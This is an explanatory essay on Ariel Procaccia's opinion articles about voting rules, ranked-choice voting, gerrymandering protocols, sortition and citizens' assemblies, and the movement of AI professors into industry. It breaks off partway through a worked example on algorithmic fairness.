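# Ariel Procaccia's opinion articles on AI, algorithms and democracy

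## Procaccia's articles and the case for better voting rules

Ariel Procaccia is a Harvard computer scientist who studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, a field called computational social choice. He has worked in it since his doctorate, which he received from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in 2009 with a thesis titled "Computational Voting Theory", according to the Israel Academy of Sciences and Humanities' profile, *Ariel Procaccia 2006-2007*. He then spent years at Carnegie Mellon University. He now holds a named chair at Harvard and is also a visiting researcher at Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to the Foresight Institute's page, *Ariel Procaccia*. Much of his other research concerns fair division, or how to split rent or goods so that nobody has good reason to envy anybody else. Several free websites apply his research. Spliddit divides things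 like rent, RoboVote helps groups choose among options, and Panelot draws citizens' panels by lot.

Procaccia has also written for general readers since 2016. As of July 2026, his publication list had twenty such articles: thirteen in Bloomberg Opinion, four in The Washington Post and one each in Wired, Scientific American and The New York Times. Two have co-authors. Thirteen of the twenty date from 2019 and 2020, after he announced in the note *Bloomberg Opinion* (2019) that he planned to write for Bloomberg regularly. About eight are on democracy, including district maps and choosing lawmakers by lottery, and four are on AI. The other eight cover peer review, statistical significance, the pandemic, quantum computing, online conferences, the homeopathy in *Frozen 2* and, in the latest article, from February 2026, global university rankings that put China ahead. In *Op-ed about university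 rankings in The New York Times* (2026), Procaccia calls these rankings an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Nothing newer seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

### The argument in Wired

The first of the twenty articles came out on 16 December 2016, five weeks after the presidential election. In *Op-ed in Wired* (2016), posted that day, Procaccia described it as a piece about computational social choice, "although I don't call it that". The article is the best introduction to the theory behind his other articles on democracy.

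*Science Can Restore America's Faith in Democracy* starts with plurality voting, in which each voter names one candidate and the candidate named most often wins. Procaccia calls this "a bad idea, or at least a badly outdated one", and says that experts on voting agree unanimously. One reason is that a plurality ballot records little about a voter's preferences. With five candidates, a voter can fill it in only five ways but could rank all five in 120 ways, so a rule that uses rankings has far more information.

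The Marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French mathematician, treated votes as noisy estimates of which candidate is best, and Peyton Young, a game theorist, clarified the mathematics of that idea in 1988. Research has produced better voting systems, but national elections still don't use them. Procaccia says this is because changing an election system usually takes an election, where short-term politics can win out over scientific reasoning.

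Procaccia puts his hopes in online tools that cities, organisations and groups of friends can adopt without anyone's permission. Residents of New York, Boston, Chicago and Seattle had used one, built by a Stanford team, to help allocate millions of dollars of public money. All Our Ideas, a Princeton project, ranks ideas by having people choose between pairs of them, and had collected about 14 million votes. Procaccia's own example is RoboVote. He concedes that this is democracy on a small scale, "for now".

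### One election, three winners

The choice of voting rule can change who wins. Suppose 100 voters rank three candidates. Forty put A first, then C, then B. Thirty-five put B first, then C, then A. The last 25 put C first, then B, then A.

| Rule | How the count goes | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | First places: A 40, B 35, C 25 | A |
| Instant-runoff voting | C has the fewest first places and drops out; C's 25 ballots pass to B, who beats A 60 to 40 | B |
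| One-to-one contests | C beats A 60 to 40 and beats B 65 to 35 | C |

Plurality elects a candidate whom 60 of the 100 voters rank last. Instant-runoff voting, which Americans usually call ranked-choice voting, avoids that. It eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, transfers those ballots to the next choice marked on them, and repeats until someone has a majority. Here it elects B, although 65 voters prefer C. C is the Condorcet winner, the candidate who beats every other in a one-on-one majority contest, but is eliminated first because most of C's support is in second places, which the first round does not count.

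Campaigners for ranked ballots often claim that the system solves the spoiler problem, in which a losing candidate changes the result by drawing votes from a similar rival. *Plurality wins in the 2026 midterms* (Buskey, Otis and Hutchinson, 2026), written for the advocacy group FairVote, makes this claim. The system does solve the problem in the most common case, where a minor candidate is eliminated early and their ballots transfer to other candidates. But in this example, A survives to the last round and loses to B, whereas C would have beaten B if A had not stood. A's forty supporters all prefer C to B, so by ranking honestly they got the result they liked least.

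Under instant-runoff voting, a candidate can lose by gaining support. Scientific American's *Could Math Design the Perfect Electoral System?* gives an example with 17 voters in which candidate A wins. If two voters who ranked B first and A last move A to first place, A loses. B now has fewer first-place votes and is eliminated instead of C, who beats A in the final round. The magazine reports that the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, had the same defect, because the winner, Bob Kiss, would have lost if more voters had ranked him first.

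Electing the Condorcet winner is not always possible, because there may not be one. One majority can prefer A to B while another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, the only rule for combining rankings that always satisfies two basic conditions is a dictatorship, which copies one voter's ranking and ignores everybody else's. The first condition is that if everyone ranks A above B, the collective ranking does too. The second is that the collective order of A and B depends only on how voters order those two. Because of this theorem, experts can agree on what is wrong with plurality and still have good reasons to disagree about what should replace it. The theorem does not justify keeping plurality, which fails the second condition in the election above, where C would beat A if B were removed.

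### Estimates or wishes

Condorcet's pairwise winner can be defined without a theory of what votes are. A more ambitious argument assumes that the candidates have a true order of merit and treats votes as noisy estimates of it. Suppose each voter, comparing any two candidates, ranks them correctly with some probability *p* above one half, independently of other voters and other pairs. The best estimate of the true order is then the one that makes the ballots cast most likely. Each pair on which a ballot agrees with a proposed order contributes a factor of *p* to the likelihood, and each disagreement contributes a factor of 1 − *p*. Since *p* is greater than 1 − *p*, the best estimate is the order with the most agreements.

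In the 100-voter election, each ballot compares three pairs, giving 300 comparisons in all. The order C, B, A agrees with 65 + 60 + 60 = 185 of them. The order of the plurality count, A, B, C, agrees with 40 + 40 + 35 = 115, the fewest of the six possible orders. Even if voters judge each pair correctly only 51 percent of the time, the ballots are about sixteen times as likely under the first order as under the second. On this view, plurality wastes information and, in this election, also gives the order that the evidence supports least.

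All of this assumes that an election has a correct answer. A voter who wants lower taxes and a voter who wants better-funded schools may understand the candidates equally well and still rank them in opposite orders. Neither has made a mistake, so there is no error for the statistics to average away. That is the main objection to basing the case for better voting rules on Condorcet's estimates, and it seems to me strongest for the national elections that the Wired article proposes to improve.

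Procaccia and colleagues launched the polling site RoboVote on 7 November 2016, the day before the presidential election, as Procaccia (2016) noted in *RoboVote*. People setting up a poll choose whether to collect opinions about a matter of fact or personal preferences, and the site applies a different method to each. A poll on which product prototype will sell best is about a fact, while a poll on where a family should spend its holiday is mostly about preferences. The titles on Procaccia's list divide in the same way. *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* (2016) belongs with the facts, and *Optimal Social Choice Functions: A Utilitarian View* (2015) with the preferences.

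The utilitarian approach assumes that each voter would get some amount of satisfaction from each candidate. A ranking shows the order of those amounts but not their size, so the aim is to pick the candidate with the smallest worst-case loss, measured as the total satisfaction voters would have gained from a better choice. Each of the 100 voters is assumed to have one unit of satisfaction, spread over the three candidates in line with the voter's ranking. If C wins, the worst case is that A's supporters care only about A, B's supporters care only about B, and C's own supporters are indifferent. A would then have produced 40 units more than C. The same calculation gives a worst possible loss of 45 units if B wins and 47.5 if A does, so C is again the safest choice.

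Measuring the loss as a ratio, however, reverses the order. The best alternative could be worth 5.8 times as much as C, 4.9 times as much as B and 4.6 times as much as A. When votes express wishes, therefore, the case against the plurality winner in this election depends on how the loss is measured, and the ballots can't determine which measure to use.

The reply also works better for a website than for a country, because a general election mixes the two kinds of question. On the same ballot, voters judge the candidates' competence, about which they can be wrong, and express what they want from government. The objection leaves only the simpler argument from majority rule, which is that if anyone but C takes office, most voters would have preferred C to the winner.

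### Ranked-choice voting since 2016

When Procaccia wrote, Maine had just become the first state to adopt instant-runoff voting, and he expected the state to use it for governor, Congress and the state legislature. Maine uses it for Congress but not in general elections for state offices, because the state constitution calls for a "plurality of votes". In April 2026 Maine's highest court advised that a proposed law extending ranked ballots to those elections would be unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Law's *Maine Supreme Court Rules Against Expanded Ranked-Choice Voting* (2026).

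Ranked choice voting has done better in cities. Sumpter (2026), in *A big night for ranked choice voting*, counts ten cities that used it in 2016 and expects the total to pass fifty cities, counties and states, home to over 17 million people. Sumpter runs FairVote, so the tone is cheerful, but use of the system has grown. In November 2026 voters in Longmont, Colorado, adopted it, and a measure in Irvine, California, was ahead in early counts. Honolulu voters rejected it, as Winger (2026) reported in *Ranked Choice Voting Leads in Longmont, Colorado and Irvine, California*.

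Most states still use plurality. Buskey and colleagues found that two senators, 17 members of the House and the governor of Tennessee won in November 2026 even though most voters chose someone else. Seventeen is about 4 percent of the House, so nearly all House winners had a majority. That figure probably makes plurality look slightly better than it is, because some candidates don't run for fear of being spoilers.

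Meanwhile, a growing number of states have banned ranked-choice voting. Florida and Tennessee passed the first bans in 2022, according to Ballotpedia's *More states banned ranked-choice voting in 2024 than any other year*. Indiana became the eighteenth state to do so in February 2026. Ryan reports in *Indiana becomes the 18th state to ban ranked-choice voting* that when the bans passed, Republicans controlled both legislative chambers in all eighteen states and the governorship in sixteen. *Report Explores Partisan Preferences Toward Ranked Choice Voting*, from the University of Illinois's Institute of Government and Public Affairs, compares referendum results across eight states and five municipalities and finds less support for the system wherever Donald Trump's vote was higher. Procaccia's warning about short-term politics has proved largely right, though he saw elections as the obstacle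 and most of the bans came from legislatures.

Alaska voters approved the system in 2020, together with an open primary that sends the top four candidates to the general election. They first used it in August 2022 to fill a vacant seat in the US House. Mary Peltola, a Democrat, won about 40 percent of first choices, ahead of the Republicans Sarah Palin, with about 31 percent, and Nick Begich, with about 29. Begich was eliminated, and enough of his supporters ranked Peltola second, or ranked nobody second, that she beat Palin by three points. But ballot records the state later released show that Begich would have beaten Peltola head-to-head by about five points and Palin by more than twenty.

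So the Condorcet winner came third, as C did in the 100-voter election. Palin was the spoiler, because Begich would have won if she had not been on the ballot. With the same first choices, plurality would also have elected Peltola, who led on those. The Alaska result is therefore a poor argument for going back to plurality, but it is a fairly good argument for a rule based on one-to-one contests.

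Alaskans have since voted twice on whether to repeal ranked-choice voting. In 2024 repeal failed by 743 votes out of more than 320,000. It failed again in November 2026, with 53.5 percent against in the unofficial count in Percival's (2026) *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*. The critics in Percival's account complain of confusing ballots, long-shot candidates who reach the general election and stronger ones who withdraw after the primary. The 2026 Senate ballot listed two Dan Sullivans, the sitting senator and a retired teacher. None of the complaints Percival lists is about the defeat of a Condorcet winner.

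## Fair district maps and lawmakers chosen by lottery

A better voting rule does little good if one party draws the districts. In 2012 Democrats won 51 percent of Pennsylvania's vote for the US House but only five of its 18 seats. In most states whoever controls the legislature also controls the map, and can draw districts to favour a party or group, which is called gerrymandering. The usual remedy is an independent commission, but somebody has to find people who really are independent. Procaccia helped design a procedure that needs only the two parties.

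### I cut, you freeze

*There's Another Way to Solve Gerrymandering. It's as Simple as Cake* appeared in The Washington Post in February 2018. Procaccia wrote it with Wesley Pegden, a mathematician at Carnegie Mellon. Its subject is a procedure inspired by cake-cutting, which the two had analysed in a paper with Dingli Yu, as Procaccia (2018) noted in *Op-ed about redistricting in the Washington Post*. When two people share a cake fairly, one cuts and the other chooses. The districting version takes more rounds:

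1. One party draws a complete map of the state.
2. The other party picks one district on that map and freezes it, which makes its borders final. It then redraws all the rest.
3. The first party freezes one of the redrawn districts and redraws what is left. The parties keep alternating until no district remains to freeze.

Each party draws about half of the final districts, but its opponent chooses which of its drawings to keep.

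Suppose a state has ten districts, 40 percent of its voters support Party A and 60 percent support Party B, and mapmakers can group voters however they like. If A drew the map alone, it could win seven seats by putting 57 percent support for itself in each of seven districts and none in the other three. If B drew the map alone, it could win all ten seats with 60 percent in each. Under the protocol, when both parties play as well as possible, A wins four seats if it draws first and three if B does.

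A can win four seats by opening with the map just described. B freezes one of the three districts without A voters, which wins B a seat but uses up a full district of its supporters. B then spreads both parties' voters evenly over the nine remaining districts, so A has to freeze one that B wins. A packs B's voters together again, and B freezes another of those packed districts. This leaves A with 51 percent of the voters in the last seven districts, and it wins four of them.

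Pegden, Procaccia and Yu (2017) showed in *A partisan districting protocol with provably nonpartisan outcomes* that, as the number of districts grows, a party with a share *α* of the voters, up to one half, ends up with a share 2*α*² of the seats. A party with 40 percent of the voters therefore wins 32 percent of the seats, and a party with 50 percent wins half. The smaller party still gets less than its proportional share, but which party draws first hardly matters, and no party can win most of the seats with a minority of the voters. On the same assumptions, Pennsylvania's Democrats would have won nine or ten seats in 2012.

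A simpler version, in which each party freezes districts it drew itself, would bring each party's share of seats closer to its share of votes. Pegden and colleagues preferred their own protocol because the simpler one lets each party do as it likes with half the state, including packing a minority into one district or protecting its incumbents. For any group as large as one district's population, their protocol lets either party ensure that no district contains more than 2/√*n* of the group, where *n* is the number of districts. With 36 districts, that limit is a third of the group. With four or fewer, the formula gives the whole group or more, so the guarantee has no effect.

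The result on seats assumes that mapmakers can group any voters into a district. Real districts have to be connected, many states also require them to be compact, and Democrats and Republicans are often neighbours. Pegden and colleagues expect the general balance to hold under these constraints, but not the exact formula. The error can be large. In Massachusetts, George W. Bush won 35 percent of the vote in 2000, which should be worth two of today's nine seats under the protocol. But his voters were spread so evenly that no possible district had a Bush majority, so no procedure could have given Republicans a seat.

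The model also has only two parties, and it counts a district as safe at 50.1 percent. When both parties play well, the districts end up lopsided, because the weaker party packs the stronger party's voters together and the stronger party freezes those districts. *The Fairness of Redistricting Ghost* (2024) reviews several rival methods. One gives both parties roughly the average of their best and worst possible results, but it needs an independent authority to propose the dividing lines.

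The largest obstacle is getting the party in power to agree. In the ten-district example, if Party B controlled the legislature, it would get six or seven seats instead of ten.

### Testing maps in court

Courts can act without the majority party's agreement, and Procaccia wrote his next article on the subject for them. In *To Beat Gerrymandering, Do the Math*, published in Bloomberg Opinion in May 2019, he mainly proposes a test for detecting gerrymandered maps, and mentions the protocol only as one way to replace a map that judges have thrown out. A computer generates thousands of maps that respect legal and geographical constraints but ignore party. If the real map's result is very rare among them, the map is probably a gerrymander. North Carolina's vote in 2018 was almost even, but the state sent ten Republicans and three Democrats to the House. Of 24,000 random maps made by a team at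 Duke University, only 162 gave such an unbalanced result.

Several justices suspected that the test would indirectly introduce proportional representation. Procaccia answers with Massachusetts, where a map giving Democrats every seat would pass easily. The example refutes the justices, but it also shows that the test, which can detect a rigged map, doesn't help when a third of the voters win no seats because of where they live.

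The political scientist Michael McDonald objected that there are too many possible maps for anyone to know how random a sample is. Procaccia replies that drawing conclusions from samples is the point of statistics. That reply addresses the number of maps but not the worry that a program might favour some over others. His better answer is a 2017 theorem by Pegden and others that allows a rigorous test even when the sample is not perfectly random.

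The Supreme Court did not adopt the test, holding in June 2019 that federal judges have no authority to curb partisan gerrymandering. *A Better Way to Fix Gerrymandering* (RealClearPolicy, 2019) welcomed the ruling as a chance to try something better. State courts and politicians could still act.

The politicians instead drew more gerrymanders. States normally redraw their maps once a decade, after the census. In 2025 Texas Republicans, with President Trump's support, redrew theirs early, and California's Democrats responded with their own map, which voters approved. According to Cameron's *Why Republican redistricting flopped* (2026), nine states had new maps by the 2026 midterms, although Ohio's constitution required a new one and Utah's followed a court ruling. In April 2026 the Supreme Court struck down Louisiana's map as a racial gerrymander and weakened the Voting Rights Act. A month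 later the state eliminated a majority-Black district (PBS News, *Louisiana passes new congressional map to eliminate majority-Black district*, 2026).

Republicans then did very badly in the election. Cameron counts nine redrawn districts that forecasters had rated as toss-ups or leaning Democratic, and Republicans lost them all. But those were the seats where the new maps had looked weakest for the party. Rakich (2026), in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, finds that the party still won more seats than it would have under the old maps, and that redistricting gained it seats in Texas and Florida but may have backfired in North Carolina.

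The incentive to gerrymander therefore remains. At least four more states could redraw their maps before 2028, according to *Four States May Redraw Their Congressional Maps After Midterm Blue Tsunami* (Stanton, 2026). Cake-cutting still has admirers, including the newsletter Wake Up To Politics, which nevertheless gave it no chance of adoption before the midterms. Scientific American's *Math Can’t Solve Gerrymandering* (2024) argues more broadly that geometry will not be enough unless people also fight the values behind gerrymandering. The past two years support that argument, because mathematicians had workable methods but the people with the power to use them did not want to.

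### A raffle for House seats

In *Let’s Raffle Off Congressional Seats*, published by BloombergQuint in May 2021, Procaccia proposes using a lottery to round each state's share of House seats, and therefore its number of districts, up or down to a whole number. Voters would still elect every member. New York's population entitled it to 26.56 seats after the 2020 census, and it received 26. Procaccia would give it 26 and a 56 percent chance of a 27th.

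Separate draws for each state would not work, because the seats must add up to 435. The mathematician Geoffrey Grimmett published one solution in 2004. His method lays the states' entitlements end to end along a line in random order, then marks the line at one-unit intervals, beginning at a random point. Each state gets one seat for every mark on its stretch of the line, so New York always gets 26 or 27. In *In This Apportionment Lottery, the House Always Wins*, Gölz, Peters and Procaccia later developed another method that also gives each state its exact share on average.

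The best argument for the raffle is that small errors would barely matter. New York missed its 27th seat by 89 residents. In a lottery, 89 more residents would have raised its chance of getting that seat by about a hundredth of a percentage point. Procaccia concedes that many citizens would find the method hard to understand and trust. The lottery is also fair only before the draw, and an unlucky state would be as short of representation for the next ten years as it is today.

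### From advice to legislation

Sortition means choosing decision-makers by lot instead of by election. Procaccia's September 2019 Bloomberg Opinion article, *Lotteries Instead of Elections?*, begins with ancient Athens, where members of the Council of 500 were chosen by lot and an estimated 50 to 70 percent of citizens over 30 served at least once. The modern form is the citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group of residents who study a public question and make recommendations.

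His main example is Ireland, whose constitution had banned abortion since 1983. Politicians avoided the subject, and in 2016 parliament convened an assembly of 99 people, chosen at random but matched to the population by age, gender and geography. They heard experts and deliberated for several months, and a large majority recommended legalizing abortion with limits on the length of pregnancy. In 2018, 66 percent of voters agreed to repeal the ban.

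Procaccia (2022), in *A More Perfect Algorithm*, says such a result had been "almost inconceivable a few years earlier". He also says public opinion had been shifting since the turn of the century, which makes it hard to know how much difference the assembly made. The Irish case is good evidence that an assembly can take up a question politicians fear. It is weaker evidence for the 2019 column's claim that sortition helped create a consensus, since nobody knows how a referendum without an assembly would have gone.

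Ireland's assembly could only advise. In 2019, the parliament of Belgium's German-speaking community went a little further and set up a permanent council of 24 citizens, who serve for 18 months and organise assemblies whose recommendations parliament has to discuss. In *Who Should Craft an Israeli Constitution? A Bunch of Random People* (The Washington Post, September 2023), Procaccia and Liav Orgad would trust an assembly to write a constitution (Procaccia 2023, *Op-ed about the Israeli constitutional crisis in the Washington Post*).

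The 2019 column also describes a full legislature without elections, designed by the political scientist Terrill Bouricius. Volunteers drawn by lot would set the agenda, draft bills and oversee the rules. A separate jury of 400 would then vote on each bill after a few days of hearings. Jurors would come from the whole adult population, and service would be compulsory. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero has since defended abolishing elections in a book reviewed by Boston Review. Procaccia stops short of this, calling the Belgian council "a historic achievement" but saying it is still unclear whether anyone would want to go as far as Bouricius.

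### Who gets a seat

Few people accept an invitation to an assembly. For Climate Assembly UK, which the House of Commons commissioned in 2019, organisers wrote to 30,000 households and got 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats. Of the volunteers, 63 percent had the highest level of education, compared with 27 percent of the population. Organisers correct for this with quotas, but they must still decide which volunteers will fill them.

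*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021), a Nature paper that Procaccia co-wrote, presents an algorithm called leximin that many organisers now use. Leximin considers only lotteries over panels that meet every quota. It first makes the least likely volunteer's chance of selection as high as possible. Then, without reducing that chance, it does the same for the next least likely volunteer, and so on.

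Suppose a panel of four is chosen from ten volunteers, eight graduates and two non-graduates, with two seats for each group. Both non-graduates must serve, so their chance is 1. A lottery that always picked the same two graduates would meet the quotas but leave the other six graduates with no chance. Leximin gives each graduate a chance of 1/4. It could do this by splitting the graduates into four pairs and drawing one pair at random, although 28 pairs are possible.

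The number of possible panels in a real case is astronomical, so the method is practical only because it can work with a small fraction of them. The program starts with a few panels, computes the fairest lottery over them, then searches for the panel that would improve fairness most if added. It repeats this until no new panel helps.

The older algorithm, from the Sortition Foundation, a British non-profit, filled seats one at a time. At each step, Procaccia (2025) explains in *Sortition*, a Harvard lecture, it found the trait with the most unfilled places per remaining volunteer and picked at random among the volunteers who had it. Such an algorithm may never pick someone whose traits are all common in the pool. Flanigan and colleagues compared the two algorithms on data from ten real assemblies run by six organisations.

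| Organiser | Volunteers | Seats | Average chance | Lowest chance, older algorithm | Lowest chance, leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation | 312 | 35 | 11.2% | at most 0.32% | 6.7% |
| Sortition Foundation | 250 | 20 | 8.0% | at most 0.17% | 4.0% |
| Sortition Foundation | 161 | 44 | 27.3% | at most 0.15% | 8.6% |
| Sortition Foundation | 404 | 40 | 9.9% | at most 0.11% | 4.7% |
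| Sortition Foundation | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| Center for Climate Assemblies | 825 | 75 | 9.1% | at most 0.03% | 2.4% |
| Healthy Democracy | 239 | 30 | 12.6% | at most 0.09% | 5.1% |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | at most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| of by for* | 321 | 30 | 9.3% | at most 0.03% | 4.7% |

Leximin maximises the lowest chance of selection by design, so it was bound to do at least as well as the older algorithm on that measure, but the gap was usually large and affected many volunteers. In the median case, 46 percent of volunteers had a lower chance under the older algorithm than leximin gives to anyone. Leximin also did better in all ten cases on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that it does not try to optimise. The gains were large except for MASS LBP, whose quotas ruled out few panels.

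Even if the neglected volunteers belong to groups that volunteer more often, their chances don't even out over the whole process. Their chance of selection was typically less than a hundredth of the average, and with response rates of 2 to 5 percent, nobody can be more than 50 times likelier than average to volunteer.

Quotas create a temptation to lie. In the ten-person example, a graduate who claimed to have no degree would raise their chance of being chosen from 1/4 to 2/3. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) lists incentives to misreport among the problems that later researchers have studied, along with members who drop out.

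### Objections to lottery rule

Voters cannot remove lawmakers chosen by lottery. Procaccia treats this as an advantage, since politicians "grow a spine the moment they decide not to run for reelection". Guerrero adds that members chosen by lot would have more time to learn because they would not be raising funds or campaigning, according to Equality by Lot's *Alexander Guerrero* (2014). But members who don't have to fear the voters also have less reason to listen to them. This hardly mattered in Ireland, because the public made the final decision in a referendum. Bouricius's jury would pass laws without that check, so the objection seems decisive to me in that case unless another check replaces it.

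The Athenian argument about sharing power also does not apply to a large country. If the United States drew 535 new lawmakers every year from its roughly 260 million adults, everyone would have an equal chance of being chosen, but only about one adult in ten thousand would serve in half a century.

Self-selection is harder to fix than the algorithm makes it look. Quotas can correct for education or opinions about the climate if organisers measure them, but not for whatever makes one person in twenty willing to give up several weekends to politics. Compulsory service would correct for that, but of the schemes in Procaccia's articles, only Bouricius's jury is compulsory.

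Organisers can also influence who is selected. In *Mini-Public Selection*, Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia (2023) recall that an employee recruited seven of the Irish assembly's 99 members through personal connections. This damaged trust and gave opponents of the assembly's recommendations grounds to question them, although seven members could not have produced a large majority. The paper proposes random selection that people can check. In Michigan, organisers turned leximin's output into a list of 1,000 panels and drew the winning number live with lottery machines. Each volunteer could see how many of the panels included them.

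A public draw shows that nobody picked the members, but not who picked the experts or worded the question. Those choices may matter more than the choice of members, because deliberation is supposed to change members' minds. Flanigan and colleagues acknowledge that an assembly's final opinions may differ from the public's. Bouricius does address who sets the agenda, which he would also leave to people drawn by lot.

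### An assembly for frontier AI

The most ambitious recent proposal for a citizens' assembly concerns the pace of AI development. The political scientist Hélène Landemore, writing with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, makes it in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026). The article starts from statements in favour of slowing down that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI made in September 2026. Neither the companies nor the governments in Washington and Beijing want to slow down alone.

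Landemore and Tang compare this to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Every hunter prefers the stag, so each will stay without being forced if assured that the others will too. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators inspect their systems, but Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators who are engaged by the labs and apply the labs' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival. They want an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the labs and national governments.

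Independence would make such a world assembly more credible, but it would also leave it without the parliamentary request and national referendum that turned the Irish recommendation into law. A lab or government would therefore follow the assembly's recommendations only if it expected its rivals to do the same.

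## What the columns say about artificial intelligence

Procaccia's first column about AI, *Tech Giants, Gorging on AI Professors Is Bad for You*, appeared in Bloomberg Opinion in January 2019. He described it as a piece about the "tragedy of the commons" in AI research. Each company gains by hiring professors, whatever its rivals do, but the hiring is harmful overall. The title addresses the companies, so the warning is about their own interests as well as the universities'.

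### Professors as a common pasture

The idea goes back to William Forster Lloyd, an English economist who asked in 1833 why cattle on common land were so puny. A herder who adds a cow gets all the profit from it, but all the herders share the loss of grass, so each herder keeps adding cows until the pasture is poor for everybody.

In AI, the professors who train the industry's future staff are a shared resource, like the pasture in the tragedy of the commons. Suppose ten companies recruit from the same universities. A professor is worth $3 million to the company that hires them, but the graduates they would have taught are worth $10 million to the industry, or $1 million to each company. Hiring a professor therefore gains a company a net $2 million, whether or not the others hire too. But if each of the ten companies hires one, each gains $3 million from its own hire and loses $10 million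 from the ten hires combined.

The result depends on invented figures. If a professor did $12 million worth of work in a company, the industry would be right to hire them. A company that employed most of the graduates would also bear most of the loss, so it would have a reason to hold back from hiring professors. Whether hiring professors is "bad for you" is therefore an empirical question.

The best evidence comes from a study of start-ups that two finance researchers, Gofman and Jin, began around the time of the column. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2022), they counted 211 AI professors who left North American universities, fully or partly, between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 took jobs in industry and 62 founded companies. The researchers then looked at 504 people who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and later founded AI start-ups.

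Classes produced fewer founders when more tenured professors had left four to six years before graduation. A one-standard-deviation increase in departures was associated with nearly 5 percent fewer founders and 20 percent less early funding for their companies, a reduction of about $1.66 million. Departures one to three years before graduation had no significant effect. This timing fits the explanation that students lost knowledge, because students already enrolled could learn something before the professor left.

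Gofman and Jin also tested other explanations. If a local slump had caused both the departures and the lack of start-ups, it should have most affected founders who stayed in town, but the 87 percent of founders who set up in other cities were affected more. Start-ups in other kinds of information technology showed no effect. The universities also did not become worse at attracting PhD students who won prestigious AI fellowships.

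This is good evidence that departures harm students, but weaker evidence for the claim in the column's title, because a technology giant may not mind having fewer start-ups to compete with. The study also measures founders, not the supply of skilled employees that the argument about the commons depends on.

The flow of AI researchers to industry has grown since 2019. A study of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States, summarised by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, found that 68 percent worked in industry by 2019, up from 48 percent in 2001. Pay explains much of the shift. The earnings needed to be in the top 1 percent rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry, but only from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities. Researchers who moved permanently published 65 percent fewer papers a year. About 70 percent of those who switched were still in industry five years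 later, according to *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. The article also cites a rough count by The Atlantic of more than 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies.

Most of the movers are young. Schneier's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites a model in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. Gofman and Jin found no significant effect when untenured professors left, but their study covered students who graduated by 2018, so it could not measure the later effect of losing young stars who would have become the tenured professors of the 2030s.

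However, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, concluded that a distorted job market did not cause the shortage of AI professors, according to Inside Higher Ed. It found that AI experts still wanted academic careers and pointed to universities' own hiring. The report came before the 2026 recruitment drive, but *The AI brain drain* (Gofman, 2021) supports part of it. When a university replaced a departed professor with someone of similar standing, the departure's effect on start-ups was too small to measure.

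Replacing the professor only partly solves the problem, because an established replacement usually comes from another university, which then has the same gap. The standard remedies for an overused commons are to limit everyone's use or to charge for it. In the example above, any charge over $2 million would deter a company from hiring the professor. If the company hired the professor anyway, the money could pay to train and employ new academics.

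### Part-time professors and the Meta position

Companies have long offered professors a compromise that lets them keep their university posts. Facebook, now Meta, called this "dual affiliation" and had hired at least a dozen AI researchers on these terms by 2018, according to Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018). Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, spent 80 percent of his time at the company and remained a professor at New York University. Facebook said it avoided taking too many people from any one faculty, the kind of restraint needed to preserve a commons.

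Part-time arrangements may do more harm than full departures. Gofman found that students' start-ups did worse when professors kept a university affiliation than when they left entirely. He suggests that these part-time professors have less time for students while holding a post that a full-time replacement could fill. He adds that the most prominent professors are the most likely to keep their affiliation, so the difference may partly reflect their prominence.

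Procaccia's visiting position at Meta raises the same question, but the Foresight Institute's biography does not give its terms or the share of his time it takes. He holds the post alongside his university chair, so he has not left academia, and he does not object to part-time work in the column's title or in his note about it. Whether the arrangement harms students depends mainly on how much teaching and supervision it displaces.

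Leave is another compromise, but it works for universities only if people come back. In *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, Tiku (2026) names four professors who had joined OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that year, all of them on leave. In *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, 张 reports that Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most colleagues who join AI labs on sabbatical to stay there. Gonzalez says it would be very hard to return to a university's limited equipment after using industry's computing power.

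### Bias and competing definitions of fairness

Two months after warning companies about hiring professors, Procaccia cited the former academics in those companies as a reason for optimism. In *AI Researchers Are Pushing Bias Out of Algorithms*, Procaccia (2019) starts with reports that AI disadvantages women and people of color in bail recommendations, facial recognition, self-driving cars and online advertising, and may worsen health disparities. He replies that computer scientists are working hard on the problem. Two new conferences on ethical AI had received over 400 papers that year, and two of the five award-winning papers at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 were about fairness.

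In the column, Procaccia divides the technical work into two tasks. Researchers must first define fairness mathematically, then change a learning algorithm, or adjust its output, to meet the definition. He calls the dozens of proposed definitions "an embarrassment of riches" but does not mention that some of the most popular ones contradict each other.

A tool that predicts which defendants will reoffend shows why. Suppose it flags people as high-risk in two groups of 100.

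| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged as high-risk | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, and would reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged, but would not reoffend | 10 | 4 |

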